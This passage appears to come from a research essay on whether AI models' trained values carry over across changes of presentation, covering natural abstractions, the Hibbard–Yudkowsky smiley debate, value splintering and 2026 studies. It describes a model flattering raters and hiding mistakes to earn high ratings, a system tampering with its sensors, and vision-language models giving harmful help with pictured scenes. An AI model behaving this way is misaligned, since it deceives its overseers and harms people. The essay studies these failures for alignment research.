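Wentworth thought this was unlikely, with a chance of about 10% overall. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10% to 20% chance that further training would produce a model aligned with those values. Together these give 7% to 14%, consistent with his overall estimate. So even in this optimistic account, a model will probably learn the concept but probably won't act on it.

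Wentworth's main reason is that the feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the model to learn how people produce it. A model that learned this would aim to do whatever earns high ratings, including flattering people and hiding mistakes. He acknowledges that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

These were one researcher's guesses in 2020 about full alignment with human values, which is much harder than keeping one value across a change of style. Jagadeesh and colleagues got honesty to carry over from medical conversations to programming, which suggests that the odds for a single value can be far better. Wentworth later gave a probability of at least 85% to a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about values themselves.

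The distinction matters because the hypothesis is more convincing for trees than for morality. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of theft depends on ownership rules, which vary between societies, and on evolved human social instincts. Even practical concepts can differ among people. Traditional Polynesian navigators and Western sailors had similar brains and crossed similar seas, but they had great difficulty understanding each other's ways of describing a voyage.

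Texture bias is another problem for the hypothesis, because ImageNet classifiers learned concepts of objects that differ from people's. A defender could reply that labelled still photographs are a poor way to learn about objects, and that richer data would lead to concepts closer to people's. That may be true, but more photographs did not narrow CLIP's gap on drawings, so the variety of the data seems to matter as well as the amount.

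Convergence between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most large models learn from similar collections of text and images made by people. They could arrive at similar concepts whether or not those concepts are natural. This objection may not matter much for everyday uses, since a model that learned the human concept of theft from human writing still has that concept. The source of the concept matters more in situations that human writing does not cover.

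Finally, the hypothesis is mainly about which information a system keeps, but Attachment also depends on the format of that information. Two presentations could activate the same moral knowledge in different formats, as photographs and drawings did with knowledge of objects in VGG-16. A response that a model learned with one presentation might then not appear with the other.

### What the trained response depends on

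Demonstrations rarely determine what a response should depend on. For example, the refusal to help the thief unlock the phone fits several rules. Three studies from 2026 examined how closely models' behaviour follows their representations or knowledge.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares open-weight chat models. These models represent moral content along many directions in their activations. The directions form during pretraining and survive later training almost intact, apart from a rotation. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal rather than on this broader moral representation. In Llama-3.1, refusal seemed to draw on the broader representation, but the study intervened on activations only in OLMo-3.

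If some models resemble OLMo-3, they could recognise that a plan is unfair or disloyal and still help with it, because the plan doesn't activate the signal of harm. Changing how a plan is presented could have the same effect if it weakened that signal but left the rest of the moral representation unchanged. That would resemble what happened when Gupta, Saha and colleagues gave models tools. Because OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 differ, evidence of Attachment in one family of models also may not apply to another.

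*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines questions that have no possible answer because of how they are constructed. Models often answered them anyway, even though their internal activity distinguished these questions from answerable ones. The direction that represented impossibility was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This is not very surprising, since an impossible mathematics problem is harmless. The direction for impossibility was also only partly aligned, with a similarity of 0.40, with the direction that separated responses pointing out the problem from responses ignoring it. This result is more informative, because a model that recognises an impossible question should point out the problem. The study did not involve moral judgement, but there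 is no obvious reason to expect a closer link between recognition and behaviour there.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether nine models gave in to social pressure, both towards the benchmark's answer and away from it.

| Type of question | Followed pressure towards the benchmark's answer (%) | Followed pressure away from it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2 | 31.8 |
| Moral | 36.8 | 37.1 |

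On factual questions, models followed helpful pressure more often than misleading pressure, and more capable models were better at telling the two apart (a correlation of 0.82). On moral questions, the models made no such distinction on average, and capability made no difference (−0.07). This counts against the idea that a model's moral judgement will become steadier as its understanding improves. But nine models is a small sample, and moral benchmarks have less certain answers than factual ones, so a model that gives way on a contested moral question may be showing reasonable doubt.

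The behavioural evidence also counts against assuming Attachment. Changing the narrator altered many verdicts, and Yang and colleagues found that showing a dilemma as a picture changed most models' choices. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced agents' misconduct by training on conversations in which the AI only gave advice. So training seems to affect how much a trained response depends on its usual presentation, and developers can influence this.

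*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares making ethical judgements to recognising forks. The writer, who used to work on neural networks that recognised common objects, calls the analogy loose. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but it is much less likely to recognise a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table. The post recommends training on a wider range of both the features that matter to the category, such as tines, and those that don't, such as lighting.

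In the purse example, style, narrator and task format correspond to the lighting on the fork, and whether the woman agreed to hand over her purse corresponds to the tines. Varying the presentation in training should teach a model to ignore it, while varying the facts should teach it where the value applies. But the analogy is incomplete, because the network only has to label the fork, and a model that labels a theft correctly still has to decide what to do about it.

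### How much recognition can contribute

A simple calculation shows how strong a guide recognition can be. Suppose a model has given a verdict on a situation in a familiar presentation, and now sees the same situation in a new one. Let *r* be the chance that it recognises the situation, *s* the chance that it gives the same verdict if it does, and *g* the chance that it gives the same verdict if it does not. Then

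agreement = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*g*

With hypothetical values of *r* = 0.95, *s* = 0.75 and *g* = 0.2, agreement is 0.7125 + 0.01 = 0.7225. In 400 cases, the model would recognise 380 and give the same verdict on 285 of them. It would also give the same verdict on 4 of the 20 it failed to recognise, for a total of 289.

| Change | *r* | *s* | *g* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.7225 |
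| Perfect recognition | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.7500 |
| Steadier verdicts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9125 |
| Very sparse sketches | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.3650 |

Perfect recognition would raise agreement by less than three percentage points from the starting point, because the model already recognises nearly every case. Steadier verdicts would raise it by 19 points. Recognition matters much more for very sparse sketches, where making it perfect would raise agreement from 0.365 to 0.75.

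Using the same numbers, if the model describes a very sparse sketch correctly, the chance that its verdict will match rises from 36.5% to 75%, compared with a rise from 72.25% to 75% for a clear drawing. A correct description is therefore good evidence of value transfer if the developer doubted that the model would recognise the drawing, but adds little if the developer expected it to.

The value of *g* depends heavily on which scenes the test includes. If the test contained only violations, a model that condemns everything would have a *g* of 1, because it would give the same verdict even on violations it failed to recognise. Including harmless scenes would reveal the problem, because the model would condemn those too. The value of *s* should be compared with the model's self-consistency, which may be below 1.

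Separate studies of recognition and judgement may not be enough to work out *s*, the share of recognised drawings on which a model's verdicts match its verdicts on photographs. Suppose one study finds that a model recognises half of a set of drawings, and another finds that its verdicts match on 60% of the set. Then *s* could be anything from 0.2 to 1, depending on *g*, the share of unrecognised drawings on which the verdicts match. If instead recognition is 95% and agreement is 72.25%, *s* must lie between about 0.71 and 0.76. So researchers most need to measure recognition and judgement on the same items when recognition is poor.

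### Taking a depiction for the thing

A value can also generalise too broadly, to things it was not meant to cover. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What they learned would then be built into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked whether such a system would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiling faces. He suggested that if it did, and was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

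In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory. He argued that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from deciding which category they belong to. Suppose the training data contain human smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. Two rules fit these data equally well, one that counts smileys as smiles and one that does not. A machine could distinguish smileys from human faces perfectly and still follow the first rule. Which rule is right depends on what the developers want.

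He also calculated how many rules there are to choose from. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Every way of sorting those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible rule, so the number of rules is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each new labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, but narrowing them down to one would take a label for every possible image, so any real training set leaves a vast number that fit. What a machine learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

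Hibbard was right that machines would be able to tell a smiley from a photograph of a person, as any leading vision-language model now can. But Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about which category the machine's motive would depend on, and current research supports Yudkowsky's worry. Claude's features for eyes and mouths work across several formats, which is good evidence of concept transfer. If developers rewarded a system for activating a similar feature for smiles, though, a smiley might earn the reward just as a person would.

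The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some support to Hibbard's view, since it implies that training favours some rules over others, and "happy person" might be among the favoured ones. But "smile" is also a useful concept, and it includes smiles in pictures. Yudkowsky observes that someone classifying artworks would say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. The same person would not count her as somebody whose happiness matters. Both uses are correct, but the concept needs a different boundary for each.

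Acting on a value also makes odd cases more likely. A classifier deals only with the pictures it receives, and few of them will be microscopic smileys. A system that tries to produce smiles may search for the easiest way to make something that counts as one. A rule that works on nearly every ordinary picture could then fail badly. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because a powerful system could force people's faces into permanent smiles. That failure would come from choosing smiles as the goal.

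A change of style should therefore not affect how trained values apply, but a change in whether anyone is really harmed often should. Style and real harm can vary independently, as in these versions of the purse theft.

| | Real theft | Invented theft |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic image | Footage from a street camera | A still from a film |
| Drawn image | A witness's sketch | A cartoon |

As with the cartoon held up to a street camera, a system should judge what the man does the same way in all four cases, but only the two real thefts call for helping a victim. A system that responds to the footage but ignores the witness's sketch has wrongly let style affect its response.

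In the images that models learn from, style is strongly correlated with whether the subject is real. Most photographs of people show real people, and most cartoon characters are invented. A model could therefore learn to treat anything drawn as unreal, which would usually work but would fail on the witness's sketch. Training the model to ignore style would remove this shortcut, but the model would then need other evidence about whether the event happened, such as a caption, the source of the image or what the user says about it. This evidence also matters for photographs, because realistic generated images make them a less reliable sign of a real event.

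### When the features of a concept come apart

Later work on *concept extrapolation* treats the smiling-face problem as one case of a more general problem. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the term as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. They argue that this is necessary because nearly every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. When those features no longer occur together, the old definition stops working, which they call *model splintering*.

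Their main example is death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients, even though the patients survived. People responded by adopting a definition based on brain death, and future technology could force another revision.

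*Value splintering* occurs when this happens to a concept that a goal depends on. For example, an AI system might aim to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The readings are a good guide to carbon dioxide levels until the system finds that it can interfere with the sensors. Franklin and colleagues also describe a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the drains that doctors insert to treat them. This resembles texture bias, except that the shortcut could affect patients.

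The primer explains the problem more clearly than the solution. It recommends retraining systems as the world changes, testing them on varied data, and extending a concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. But someone has to decide which part of the meaning to preserve. Yudkowsky makes this point with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether withdrawing her life support was murder, because no one then had been in her condition. Extending the concept of death to her case required a new moral judgement.

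One partial remedy is for a system to find several rules that fit its training data and ask a person which is right. The HappyFaces benchmark tests the first step, finding the rules. In its labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". Unlabelled photographs include some mismatches, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which photographs are mismatched. An early method averaged 92.5% accuracy across the two when 10% of the unlabelled photographs were mismatches. That is well above the 75% that almost random methods can reach, but the images differ in only two obvious ways, far fewer than a theft in a fable and a theft in a news item.

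### Predicting how training on one value affects others

The closest direct test of how trained values generalise is by Liu and colleagues (October 2026). They asked whether a model's internal activity, measured before training, can predict how training on one value will affect others. They tested transfer between values, such as from honesty to fairness, rather than between presentations, and all their scenarios were in text.

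Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained four open models from the Olmo and Qwen families on 49 of these values, with a separate copy for each value. One version of the experiment used 4,000 preference comparisons per value, and another used demonstrations. They tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. Another model scored how far each choice supported a given value, which produced an average between 0 and 1.

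Let *a* be this average for value *v*₂ before training on *v*₁, and *a′* the average afterwards. The generalisation score is

*G*(*v*₁, *v*₂) = (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if *a′* ≥ *a*

*G*(*v*₁, *v*₂) = (*a′* − *a*)/*a* if *a′* < *a*

Suppose that training a model on honesty raises its score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so *G* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the score had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, *G* would be −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A *G* of 1 means that after training on one value, the model always followed the other, and −1 means that it never did. For each model and training method, the values of *G* form a table with 49 rows and 66 columns.

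The researchers tried to predict these tables by measuring how similar the values were. The simplest method compared short written descriptions of the values. The more successful methods used the model's activity. One of these gave each value a *persona vector*, which is the average activity for responses that support the value minus the average for responses that oppose it. The researchers then checked whether pairs of values with similar vectors also had high generalisation scores.

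| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the generalisation scores |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of the values | 0.05 |
| Best methods based on activity | 0.45 |
| Highest possible for a measure of similarity | about 0.89 |

The ceiling is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture how generalisation differs between them. For example, training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is useful, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

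The failure of the descriptions is the most relevant result for the argument from recognition. Two values can sound alike yet have little effect on each other in training. The descriptions may have done badly partly because a small, separate model converted them into vectors. But when the researchers gave the same model examples of behaviour that supported or opposed each value, its predictions improved substantially. So much of the useful information was in how a value applies to particular cases, which the short descriptions left out. By analogy, knowing that a model names the same event in a photograph and a cartoon may tell us less about how it behaves than comparing its activity as it responds to each.

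In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that went against those values and checked whether the model returned to them. Models did so more reliably when the values in their training set were similar as measured by persona vectors (correlation 0.43). Similarity between descriptions again predicted little (0.12, not statistically significant). This experiment comes slightly closer to testing a change of presentation, because the inserted reply changes the context in which the model chooses, but the style of the text stays much the same.

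The study also supports a limited form of convergence. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same across the four models and two training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this agreement, but we would also expect it because the models learned from similar text. The researchers did not compare the pattern with people's judgements of which values are alike.

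Their score could easily be adapted to presentations. A researcher would measure how well a model follows one value in ordinary chat, comic strips and fables, train it on that value in chat, and measure again. If its score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in chat and from 0.6 to 0.8 in comic strips, training would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 in chat and 50% in comic strips. Repeating this with training in each presentation would produce a table of transfer between presentations. Researchers could then test whether recognition, or similarity in the model's activity, predicts the entries.

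### Testing conduct on restyled images

No study seems to have measured both recognition and moral verdicts on the same restyled items. The closest is *Reading Scene States* by Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), which mainly studies how vision-language models can end up giving harmful help when they interpret pictured scenes. They showed 75 scenes from the web in five styles each (the original image, pixel art, a pencil sketch, an oil painting and film noir), with the same question each time. Another model judged whether each response gave detailed help with the harmful activity the scene implied.

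Style made little difference to the average rate of harmful help across eight models, which was 61.5% for the original images and between 57.0% and 61.7% for the other styles. Wu and colleagues did not ask the models what the pictures showed, but they counted a response as harmful only if it fitted the implied activity. The models must therefore have understood many of the restyled scenes, unless they could answer from the questions alone.

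Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna gave harmful help with 64.0% of the original images but 50.7% to 53.3% of the restyled ones. With 75 scenes per style, the larger gap amounts to ten scenes, so chance could explain part of it. Stable averages also don't show that a model treated each scene consistently, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. To detect those changes, researchers would have to report how often a model's response to the same scene changed between styles.

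These models failed in more than half of the cases with the original images, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about value transfer. A model has to act on a value in one presentation before anyone can test whether the value carries over to another. A more informative test would take the scenes in which a model behaved well with the original image and check whether it still behaved well with the sketch.

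A more direct test would start with situations that a model handles well in a familiar form and redraw each in several styles. In separate conversations, researchers would ask the model what is happening, ask whether it is wrong, and request help that a model with the trained value should refuse. They would repeat the questions about the original to measure self-consistency, and include matched scenes where nobody does anything wrong. The set should also include some very sparse sketches, because estimating *g* requires enough unrecognised drawings. If the model recognised 95% of 1,000 drawings, only 50 would be left for the estimate.
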